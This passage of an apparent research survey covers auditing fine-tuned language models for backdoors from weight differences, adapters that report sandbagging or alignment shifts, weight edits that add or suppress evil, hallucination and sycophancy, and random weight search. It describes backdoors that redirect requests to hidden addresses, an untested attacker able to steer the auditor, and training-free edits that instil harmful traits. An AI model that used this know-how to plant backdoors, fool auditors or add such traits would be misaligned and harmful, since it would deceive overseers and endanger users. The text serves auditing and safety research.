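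The reviewer's verdict also depended on which addresses the brief allowed requests to go to. The reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the brief allowed addresses ending in ".invalid", but 42 when it allowed a different ending.

Much of this success is due to the page, though. Bulut wrote a short script that checks whether a new word is raised at a token from a host name or path. It also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, along with 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across all the test conditions, the script's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and shouldn't flag) was 88.8 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for the language model. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

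Running the models worked at least as well as examining their weights. The original and fine-tuned models each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, which took twelve runs and didn't require the trigger. A script then listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. From this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The reviewer caught seven models only this way and one only from the weights, a difference that is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

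The gap was much wider for LoRA adapters. The reviewer flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from their outputs but none from their weights. These adapters changed only the attention layers, so the last MLP layer was the same in both models and the second table was empty. The first table contained a form of "invalid" for just seven adapters. Petrowitsch and colleagues did find backdoor words in LoRA weight differences, so this is a failure of this kind of page.

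The method also struggled with backdoors that it wasn't designed for:

| Hidden change | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Requests go to a ".localhost" address | 14 of 16 |
| Requests go to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request goes to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changes | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

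The page seems to work when fine-tuning replaces one whole token with another at a place the example tasks cover. A smaller open-weight model, given the same pages, flagged none of the 47 main backdoors. In a first check on a larger subject model, Gemma 3 1B, all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones were flagged. But a simple threshold on the most unusual row gave the right answer in all 81 reviews on Gemma, while GPT-6 Astra got three wrong.

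Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knows it. Such an attacker controls the weights that the script uses to compute the page, so they might be able to influence what the reviewer reads.

### Evidence or a guess

A language model can write a plausible account of a fine-tune without any evidence, because many fine-tunes are alike. One way to check for this is to remove the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, including every row with a form of "invalid", the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models. The reviewer still flagged 41 when Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows. In all 20 reviews where it was given no page, it gave a probability of exactly 50 percent.

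This is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the telling rows. The brief and the prompt may still have influenced them, because both mentioned where requests go. In 11 of 12 false alarms on clean models, the reviewer's main finding was a replaced word in a host name or path, the kind of change it had been warned about.

Another of Bulut's controls was less informative. It used clean models whose training answers contained ".invalid" addresses as often as a backdoored model's, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged 5 of 640. But the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of the 736 pages made from such models, so the reviewer almost never had to tell a familiar word from a hidden rule.

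In the Diff Interpretation Tuning test, all 100 models received the same question and each had a different topic, so no single guess could have scored well. Goel and colleagues can therefore be confident that the answers came from the fine-tuned change. The same reasoning doesn't apply when an adapter is used on a model unlike those in its training set, because the adapter may then repeat answers it has learned to give.

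Shenoy and colleagues found that when their adapters were applied to models without the behaviours seen in training, they tended to report those behaviours anyway, above all on the unmodified base model. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), 33.0 percent of answers about two models that sandbagged reported it, as did 15.8 percent of answers about other misaligned models that didn't. Adding many harmless behaviours to the training mix cut correct reports on one group of misaligned models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent, perhaps because the adapter had learned that harmful answers were less likely to be right.

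To reduce invented reports, Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage that favours accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. This increased the share of correct reports, but they still list a high false-positive rate as a limitation.

An explanation should also be more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tunes that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests differed from its base model's, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud. The table shows accuracy on models not used to train the adapters.

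| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in training | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Adapter with separate access to the change | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four columns. It did better on a measure that weights rare and common answers equally, so it wasn't merely guessing. But an auditor who read only its fluent reports would probably trust them too much. The third method in the table gives the adapter W₀x and ΔWx as separate inputs, so it can process the fine-tuned change directly. This method was more accurate, though it beat the constant answer by less than one point on new Gemma categories.

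Yoshida and colleagues also traced how the change reached the answer. They chose ten pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model had become safer and the other riskier, and the adapter answered correctly for both. The two models received identical text, so their different answers had to come from fine-tuning. The researchers then copied activations from one model into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much the answer changed.

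With the standard adapter, copying only ΔWx had little effect and sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. The largest effects came from copying the outputs of the base weights in late MLP layers. Those weights are the same in both models, so their outputs differ only because fine-tuning changed the activations they received. In this experiment, the adapter therefore relied mostly on changes the fine-tuned weights had made to the residual stream earlier in the model, which is closer to reading activations than reading weights.

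## Adding and removing behaviours by moving the weights

The weight difference that an auditor splits with SVD can also serve as a task vector, τ, for editing a model. An engineer can add any multiple of it to the base model's parameter vector, θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + λτ.

Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model.

*Task Vector Bases* (2025) traces the idea to Ilharco and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that this arithmetic changes a model's behaviour. Adding a task vector gives the model a skill or habit, subtracting the vector suppresses that skill or habit, and adding several vectors can give a single model several skills. To make a model less toxic, for instance, an engineer can fine-tune a copy on toxic text and subtract the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. Researchers have since used subtraction against false statements, social biases and hallucination (making up facts).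 The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting too large a multiple of the vector can damage a model's general abilities.

### Why this can work in a nonlinear network

If a model's output were a linear function of its weights, the effects of two task vectors would simply add up. In a transformer they needn't. One early explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output is nearly linear in them over that distance:

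f(x, θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + τ·∇f(x, θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks and added all eight task vectors to the base model. In the smallest version of CLIP, average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 71.4 percent. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation and added the same vectors, accuracy reached only 57.1 percent. The network's nonlinearity therefore contributes much of the benefit.

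"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" explains why task vectors can be added together by weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. The vectors then can't interfere with one another, even if the network is nonlinear. Suppose a model computes f(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² and both weights start at 1. Task A has only the input (1, 0) and task B only the input (0, 1), so the output starts at 1 for both. Raising w₁ by 1 changes the output to 4 on task A and leaves it at 1 on task B, and raising w₂ by 1 does the reverse. Making both changes gives 4 on both tasks, the same as each change gave separately. The model is still nonlinear in its weights, because raising w₁ by another 1 would add 5 to the output on task A, whereas the first increase added 3.

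The changes do interfere on the input (1, 1), which uses both weights. The output starts at 4 and rises to 9 with either change alone, or to 16 with both. The separate effects add up to 10, but the joint effect is 12.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured interference in CLIP by counting how often adding a second task vector changed the model's predictions on the first task. The predictions rarely changed for small multiples of the vectors, but they changed more often once both multiples exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best λ is usually below 1. Adding task vectors also seems to work only if the model was pretrained. Image models trained from random weights averaged 48.5 percent accuracy when they learned the tasks one at a time, but adding their eight task vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as no training.

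*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a similar pattern inside the network. The features of a model with two task vectors added are approximately the sum of the features of two models that each have one of those vectors added.

The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that different tasks have different inputs. Recognising cars and reading handwritten digits fit that assumption, but character traits don't, since a model can be rude or flattering in reply to almost any prompt. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that edits for different traits will combine without interfering with each other, and researchers have to test whether they do.

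### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

A task vector also requires a fine-tuned model that already shows the behaviour. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by starting from a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations while it runs.

They ask the model 20 questions, each with five instructions that call for a trait and five that discourage it, and sample ten replies to each combination. Another language model discards replies that are incoherent or don't match the instruction. For each matrix they plan to edit, they average its outputs over the remaining replies with the trait and subtract its average output over those without it. They scale the difference to length one to get the steering direction s. They also estimate μ, the matrix's average input, from the same data.

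The aim is to change the matrix W so that it pushes its output along s by itself. A rank-one edit sqᵀ does this, because it adds s(q·x) to the output for an input x. What remains is to choose q. Perin and colleagues take the SVD of W, with singular values σᵢ and input-side singular vectors vᵢ, and set

q = ±σ₁v₁ ± σ₂v₂ ± …,

where each sign is the sign of vᵢ·μ.

The vᵢ are perpendicular and have length one, so the squared length of q is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, whatever the signs. This equals the squared Frobenius norm of W, which is the sum of its squared entries. The full edit therefore has the same Frobenius norm as W, and a coefficient α sets what fraction of the edit to add.

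The signs matter for the direction of the push. With this choice,

q·μ = σ₁|v₁·μ| + σ₂|v₂·μ| + …,

which can't be negative. The average input therefore never moves away from the trait, and no other choice of signs would push it further towards the trait.

If W = diag(3, 4), μ = (1, 1) and s = (1, 0), the singular vectors are the coordinate axes, and μ has a positive component along both, so q = (3, 4). The edit sqᵀ has rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). Its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, the same as W's, and it sends μ to (7, 0). Adding the edit with α = 0.04 changes the output for μ from (3, 4) to (3.28, 4).

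Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input, but the effect of a rank-one edit depends on the input x through q·x. This edit pushes the input (1, −1) slightly away from the trait, so the guarantee applies only to the average input.

If two traits have the same μ, they also have the same q, and the sum of their edits is

s₁qᵀ + s₂qᵀ = (s₁ + s₂)qᵀ.

Adding the edits is then the same as making a single edit with the sum of the steering directions. In practice this is only approximately true, because Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait. In the example, a trait with μ = (1, −1) would have q = (3, −4). The equation also describes only one matrix's output, so the behaviours themselves won't necessarily combine.

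### Adding a trait

Perin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three traits: "evil", hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They edited the attention output matrices in 6 to 17 consecutive layers, with α between 0.03 and 0.05. GPT-4.1 mini then scored 200 replies per model from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how strongly they showed the trait. The table gives the average trait scores.

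| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Training-free edit | Ordinary task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 63 | 96 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 99 | 95 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 62 | 74 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 100 | 74 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

The ordinary task vector preserved GSM8K accuracy better than the training-free edit in four of the six comparisons. But the most striking difference in side effects was for evil on Llama, where the ordinary task vector reduced GSM8K accuracy from 77 to 60 percent, while the edit left it at 76. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the edit did better in five of the six comparisons, although the differences on Qwen were small.

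These scores also depend on how they were selected. For each method, Perin and colleagues reported the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70. The table therefore shows how high each method could raise the trait score before the text became too incoherent. The two evil edits were close to that limit, with coherence scores of about 71. Perin and colleagues tried five strengths for steering and five for their own edit, but they describe no such search for the ordinary task vector. On Qwen, the hallucination task vector had a trait score of 74 and a coherence score of 93, so a larger λ might well have raised its trait score.

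The comparison with steering is also uneven, because steering acted on one layer and the edits on at least six. Perin and colleagues therefore applied both methods to layer 16 of Llama alone, at a range of strengths. The edit still gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU accuracy, which they attribute to intervening on the weights. One possible reason is that the edit changes the activations differently for different inputs, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

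The method also worked on harmless traits. Humour scores, for example, rose from almost zero to 79 on Llama and 88 on Qwen. On tests unlike those used to build the edits, the effects mostly went in the expected direction but could be much smaller. The hallucination edit raised Llama's hallucination score from 17 to 99 but lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, only from 37.6 to 35.0 percent. Qwen's accuracy fell further, from 48.0 to 28.3 percent.

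### Suppressing traits and combining edits

To suppress a trait, Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of each edit and instructed the model to show the trait. The unedited models therefore score high in this test, and a lower score means better suppression.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Training-free edit | Ordinary task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 | 59 | 0 | 9 |
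| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 79 | 2 | 26 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 54 | 15 | 32 |
| Qwen, evil | 70 | 13 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 39 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 11 | 3 | 10 |

GSM8K accuracy rose or stayed within a point of the unedited model's in five of the six cases. In the sixth, hallucination on Qwen, it fell by 5.9 points.

Adding the three training-free suppressing edits together reduced Llama's scores for all three traits to below 2, with GSM8K accuracy at 79 percent. Combining the three ordinary task vectors gave Llama a hallucination score of 45, worse than the 26 from the hallucination vector alone, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 33 percent. The theory predicts this kind of interference when changes act on the same inputs. On Qwen, however, the combined ordinary vectors preserved more maths ability than the combined training-free edits, with 74 percent accuracy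 against 70.

The combined edits degraded Llama too. Its coherence in the sycophancy test dropped to 61, below the threshold of 70 that Perin and colleagues used to choose the original settings.

Suppressing one trait can also suppress others. In Qwen, suppressing hallucination reduced the evil score from 70 to 0.02, slightly lower than suppressing evil directly did, and the sycophancy score from 65 to 7. In Llama, it reduced evil from 95 to 26 and sycophancy from 92 to 51. These traits may share a common cause in the model. Another possible explanation is that the edits only make the model less willing to play an assigned role. The researchers built every steering vector by contrasting replies to opposite instructions and tested suppression with instructions that called for bad behaviour, so a model less willing to play the role would score lower on all three traits.

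### Removing one belief from a trained adapter

One way to test specificity is to remove the part of a weight change that belongs to one behaviour and compare the result with removing the part that belongs to a similar behaviour. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues did this with LoRA adapters in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*.

The researchers trained each adapter on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves. Three of the beliefs were negative (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and three were their positive counterparts (worthy, lovable and capable). The researchers then gave the model situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. They counted the model's choice as the reply to which it gave the highest average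 log-probability per token.

The training data contained only immediate reactions, but the effect spread to questions about general rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and the causes of events. On these questions, the ten models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. The effect also spread to unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" put 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability on "I don't know" as models trained on "capable".

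To find out what in the weights was responsible, Wu and colleagues split each adapter's update into a part shared by all six beliefs, a valence part that separates negative beliefs from positive ones, and a remainder specific to one belief. Suppose training on the three negative beliefs changes a single weight by 5, 4 and 6, and training on the three positive ones changes it by 1, 2 and 3. The shared part is the average of all six changes, 3.5. The negative average exceeds the positive average by 3, and the valence part is half of that difference, so it is +1.5 for a negative belief and −1.5 for a positive one. The remainder for the third negative belief is 6 − 3.5 − 1.5 = 1.

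They estimated the parts from adapters trained with two random seeds and removed the belief-specific part from adapters trained with a third. An adapter's own remainder also includes random effects of its training run, so using other seeds meant they removed only what recurs across runs.

The main measure was the share of right-valence replies in which the model chose the exact belief it was trained on. Guessing among the three replies with the right valence would give 33.3 percent.

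| Adapter | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Own belief-specific part removed | 44.8% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Part for another belief of the same valence removed | 49.9% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Only shared and valence parts kept | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Removing the adapter's own part had a larger effect than removing another belief's part in all three models, though the difference was less clear in Gemma. It hardly changed how often the models chose replies of the right valence, so the operation did separate a particular belief from general negativity or positivity. (The last row is at chance by construction, because three adapters with no belief-specific parts are identical.)

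But the removal eliminated only a fifth to two-fifths of the preference above chance. The rest may depend on directions that differ from run to run, or two seeds may be too few to estimate well the part the runs share.

Wu and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations. They measured how training changed the residual stream on 12 questions about immediate reactions, then added that change to the untrained model at one layer. Adding this one direction shifted the model's answers to the other kinds of question too, by 30 to 60 percent as much as training had.

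### Sycophancy in a single layer

The belief study examined behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained. Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, looks for the source of sycophancy, which chat models already have. The method picks a layer without using examples of sycophancy. It takes the SVD of the model's MLP matrices and chooses the layer using a signal-to-noise ratio calculated from each layer's singular values. The edit then shrinks or enlarges the dominant part of one matrix in that layer. For a matrix like diag(4, 1), shrinking the dominant part by a quarter would give diag(3, 1).

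Noël tested eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. In ten of them, shrinking the dominant singular directions of a single MLP matrix steadily reduced how often the model sided with a mistaken user in a forced choice. *Belief Without Justification*, a companion paper by Noël, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Enlarging the same directions raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

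The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the edit failed. Noël had predicted this from the model's singular values, which suggested that the behaviour was distributed across many directions. The result is encouraging for predicting whether an edit will work, but it comes from only one model.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also limits the size of the edit. The relative change has to be much smaller than 1/SNR, so with a ratio of 10 it should be far below 0.1. Larger edits damaged other abilities in complicated ways. On Gemma-4-E2B-it, however, Noël found an edit that both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

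*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses linear classifiers trained on activations to locate sycophancy in attention rather than in an MLP matrix. Perin and colleagues also got weaker control and less coherent text from editing MLP matrices than from editing attention matrices. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since editing different parts of a model may change the same behaviour. But they make it harder to say that sycophancy is located in any one part.

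The studies may not be measuring the same thing, either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a mistaken user and flattering the user as separate behaviours, and distinguishes both from genuine agreement. A test that makes the model choose between a true answer and the user's answer can't measure flattery. Even the same model can score very differently on different tests. Unedited Llama scored 4 out of 100 for sycophancy on the open-ended questions that Perin and colleagues used, but 95 percent on a test of whether it adopts a user's opinions about language-processing research.

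### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

Moving a model along a direction can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction to produce it. Suppose a model agrees with the user whenever either of two activations, a and b, is at least 1, and both equal 1 when the user states a false opinion. Setting a to 1 on a neutral prompt makes the model agree, so a is sufficient for the behaviour. But setting a to 0 when the user is wrong changes nothing, because b still equals 1. Now suppose that setting a third activation, c, to 1 also makes the model agree, but c is always 0 on real text. The model then never ordinarily uses c to produce agreement, even though changing c has that effect.

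*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a case similar to that of a and b in a study of several forms of sycophancy. Adding a set of eight activation directions to neutral runs reproduced 98 percent of the shift in behaviour for one form and 86 percent for another. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the model's behaviour by less than 7 percent. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model represents the behaviour in more than one way. A researcher who had only added the directions could easily have concluded that the model produced sycophancy through them.

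The same caution applies to adding or subtracting a training-free edit or a task vector. Subtraction isn't the same as removal. In the worked example, the output for the average input was (3, 4) and the trait direction was (1, 0). Subtracting the edit with α = 0.04 gives (2.72, 4), while removing everything along the trait direction would give (0, 4). A large enough subtraction can suppress a behaviour without changing the mechanism that produces it.

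A trait score may also fall because the model is broken. Perin and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, Steer2Edit, which also turns steering vectors into weight edits. When they combined Steer2Edit's edits against sycophancy and hallucination on Qwen, the sycophancy score was 0.06 out of 100, but almost every other score was also near zero, including coherence at 0.00 and GSM8K accuracy at 0.23 percent.

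Noël's experiment is better evidence about what a model ordinarily uses, because it shrinks something already present in the weights and the behaviour declines steadily. However, a matrix's dominant singular directions can affect its output on many kinds of text, and the loss of other abilities under larger edits suggests that these directions do more than produce sycophancy. If they produced agreement in general, shrinking them would still reduce sycophancy and enlarging them would still increase it, as Noël found. To tell sycophancy from general agreement, one would have to check whether the edited model still agrees with users who are right.

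Wu and colleagues have the best control for specificity, since removing the part for a similar belief had little effect. Their result shows that the trained models used some of the belief-specific part. It doesn't show how those weights changed the answers, or whether an ordinary model relies on the same directions when it expresses self-doubt.

This may not matter much to an engineer who only wants a less sycophantic model, provided that the edit works on realistic prompts and its side effects are tolerable. It matters more to an auditor, because one who removed the directions in *Gotta Catch them all* and declared the model free of sycophancy would be approving a model that behaved almost exactly as before.

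## Searching for a direction that produces a given behaviour

The edits in the previous section started from examples of a behaviour or from a guess about which part of the model produces it. Another approach is to try many changes to the weights and keep the ones that produce the behaviour. This requires a way to score the behaviour, which is easy for accuracy on maths problems but hard for a hidden behaviour that nobody has seen.

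### Random directions in a very large space

Blind search looks hopeless because weight space has so many dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. If only one direction produces the behaviour, a random guess has about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of reaching a cosine of even 0.0001 with it.

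Researchers usually make random changes by adding Gaussian noise, a separate random number for each weight. If these numbers have standard deviation σ, the whole step has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. With σ = 0.001 and 7 billion weights, the length is about 84, even though each weight barely changes. The step typically moves the model by only 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance.

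Even such a small movement may be enough. If a score changes linearly with the weights near the starting point, a random step raises it whenever the step has a positive component along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. This happens half the time, however many dimensions there are. But a step of the same length straight along the gradient would raise the score about 84,000 times as much, so random search can succeed only if the score is sensitive enough for a typical random step to make a noticeable difference.

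### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random steps help. They define solution density as the probability that a random change improves a model's score by at least a chosen margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ is the parameter vector, s is the score on a task and ε is Gaussian noise. If a model scores 60 percent, and 80 out of 1,000 random changes raise it to at least 65 percent, the density for a margin of five points is about 8 percent.

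The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and σ = 0.001. Density rose steadily with model size at several margins. The experiments also measured the share of 500 random changes that left a model at least as accurate as before. On GSM8K, this share rose from 0 percent in the smallest model to 64 percent in the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

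If the score were linear in the weights, about 50 percent of random changes would improve it, so the shares for the largest model aren't surprising. The smallest model is the unusual one, because nearly every random change made it worse. The changes were also longer in the larger models, since the same σ gives a total length of about 22 in the smallest model and 179 in the largest. Gan and Isola describe small models as sitting on a local peak of accuracy, and large ones as sitting in a valley with many higher peaks nearby.

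They then checked whether the same changes helped on every task. They ranked 500 random changes on each of seven tasks and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is one minus the average correlation. For example, if the three pairs among three tasks have correlations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.1 and the discordance is 0.9. A discordance of 0 means the ranking is the same for every task, and 1 means the correlations average zero.

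Discordance also increased with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that random changes to a large model produce specialists, which improve on one task and get worse at others. They call a neighbourhood full of such specialists a thicket. But if the altered models differed only in which questions they got right by chance, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated, and discordance would be close to 1 without any specialists.

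### A toy model with three regimes

To find out where thickets come from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to predict the next value of a one-dimensional signal from the values before it. They made 1,000 random changes to the network's weights and looked for ones that would continue a straight line correctly. The result depended on what the network had learned beforehand:

- With no training, none of the changes produced a good continuation, even when the researchers increased the noise. They call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
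- After training on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the changed networks continued the signal in many different ways, and some fitted the line well. This is the thicket regime.
- After training on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so no change could help much. This is the plateau regime.

Gan and Isola suggest that varied training data is what matters, but say they don't know whether this also explains thickets in language models.

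A simpler experiment suggests that variety isn't always necessary. In *When does RandOpt work?*, Liu trained a network only on short sine waves and then adapted it to a single longer one. On a wave five times as long as those in training, random guessing cut the error from 0.563 to 0.081, while Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, cut it only to 0.234. Adam did far better on a wave of the original length. Liu attributes the difference to gradients becoming less useful on long sequences, where Adam tends to produce predictions near zero. The results are tentative because they changed noticeably with the random seed.

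### RandOpt

Gan and Isola's training method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies then vote on the answer to each new question.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct under RandOpt and three established methods, all using the same amount of computation for training. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use gradients. Evolution strategies, like RandOpt, try random changes to the weights, but they combine the scores to decide which way to move the weights, then repeat from the new position.

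| Task | Unchanged | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
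| MBPP (short Python programs) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

RandOpt beat all three methods on the first five tasks when those methods gave only one answer per question. When evolution strategies also had 50 votes, RandOpt won on only three of the seven tasks. Voting also raised the scores of PPO and GRPO to about 79 percent on Countdown.

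Model size and pretraining both affected how well RandOpt worked. It didn't improve GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights, and it scored close to zero on models with no pretraining. The original code accidentally used the same noise for weight matrices of the same shape, but this seems to have made little difference. In a check on Countdown, accuracy was 54.0 percent with the shared noise and 55.6 percent with independent noise.

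Most of RandOpt's gain can come from the vote among its altered models rather than from any single direction it picks. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports that on Countdown, the unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.8 percent, the best single altered model scored 10.7 percent, and the 50 altered models voting together scored 63.6 percent.

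### Where the gains come from

Some of the improvement comes from formatting rather than reasoning. Gan and Isola examined the answers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 1,319 GSM8K questions, using a strict checker that rejected correct answers in the wrong format. RandOpt scored 86.7 percent. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the unchanged model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong, so about three-fifths of the newly accepted answers were formatting fixes. Formatting also explained much of GRPO's improvement.

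They also considered whether the models had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and the noise had simply disrupted this. They think this is unlikely, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues offered a different explanation in an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They reproduced the gains but argued that they come from producing varied answers, discarding unreliable models and taking a vote, none of which requires specialists near the original weights.

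To test their explanation, they changed less of the model. On Countdown, random changes to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct raised its accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Changing only one component of the first layer achieved at least 85 percent of that gain, whichever component they chose.

They then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to each token's output score. This might make one copy of the model slightly more likely to write "so" in every answer, and another slightly less likely. They selected the best 50 copies and combined their answers by vote, as in RandOpt. With 1,000 guesses for each method, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for random weight changes. When they used Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 guesses for each method, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations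 of model and task, and each did better in three of the other six.

Strong models didn't need the selection step. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took a vote, which scored 92.0 percent on Countdown, against 91.8 percent for random weight changes. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8 percent for this kind of voting, so their comparison probably overstated RandOpt's advantage. Selection helped weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 24.9 percent with ordinary voting, 33.2 percent with random weight changes and 40.4 percent with random token preferences.

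On the chemistry task, random weight changes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 6.3 to 31.9 percent. Always giving the most common answer would also score exactly 31.9 percent, so the increase may not reflect any improvement in chemistry.

Dufour and colleagues also tested individual models on new questions. For OLMo on Countdown, the best single altered model gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on others. A sample of the top-ranked models averaged 69.7 percent accuracy on 200 new questions, compared with 69.4 percent for randomly chosen altered models and 67.7 percent for the original. In this case, at least, a high rank was mostly luck. This makes it more plausible that chance also explains some of the spectral discordance, although they didn't test that directly.

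### Whether successful directions have anything in common

Dufour and colleagues found that the 50 highest-scoring directions were no more similar to one another than random directions. They could still have something in common, because comparing pairs reveals little in such a large space. If two successful steps of length 84 each moved a model by 0.003 along the same useful direction, three times the typical amount, this shared part would add only about one billionth to their cosine similarity. Chance typically changes the similarity by 10,000 times as much.

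Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for structure in whole groups of directions. They took the highest-scoring changes for 25 combinations of model and task, randomly split each set in half, and compared the halves. The average directions of the two halves agreed reliably in only 10 of the 25 cases. But in all 25, the few dimensions in which one half varied most overlapped with those of the other half more than random subspaces would. Successful changes may therefore share a small family of useful directions rather than one common direction. The overlap is evidence about the task only if it is absent among changes that scored badly.

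They used this structure to combine 500 random changes into a single model. Their method averages the best changes, counts those that agree with the average more heavily, and accepts the result only if it also helps on new examples. It can then repeat the search from the new weights. With Llama on the Countdown task, the combined model scored 42.3 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the best individual change. This is the best evidence here that useful directions exist near the original weights, because the combined model gave only one answer per question, so voting can't explain the gain, although better formatting might explain part of it.

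MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a July 2026 follow-up by Gan and Isola, also produces a single model. It trains one model on the answers of the best altered models, makes random changes to that model, and repeats. Four rounds brought OLMo-3-7B to 92.9 percent on GSM8K, while evolution strategies stayed just below 89 percent with the same amount of computation.

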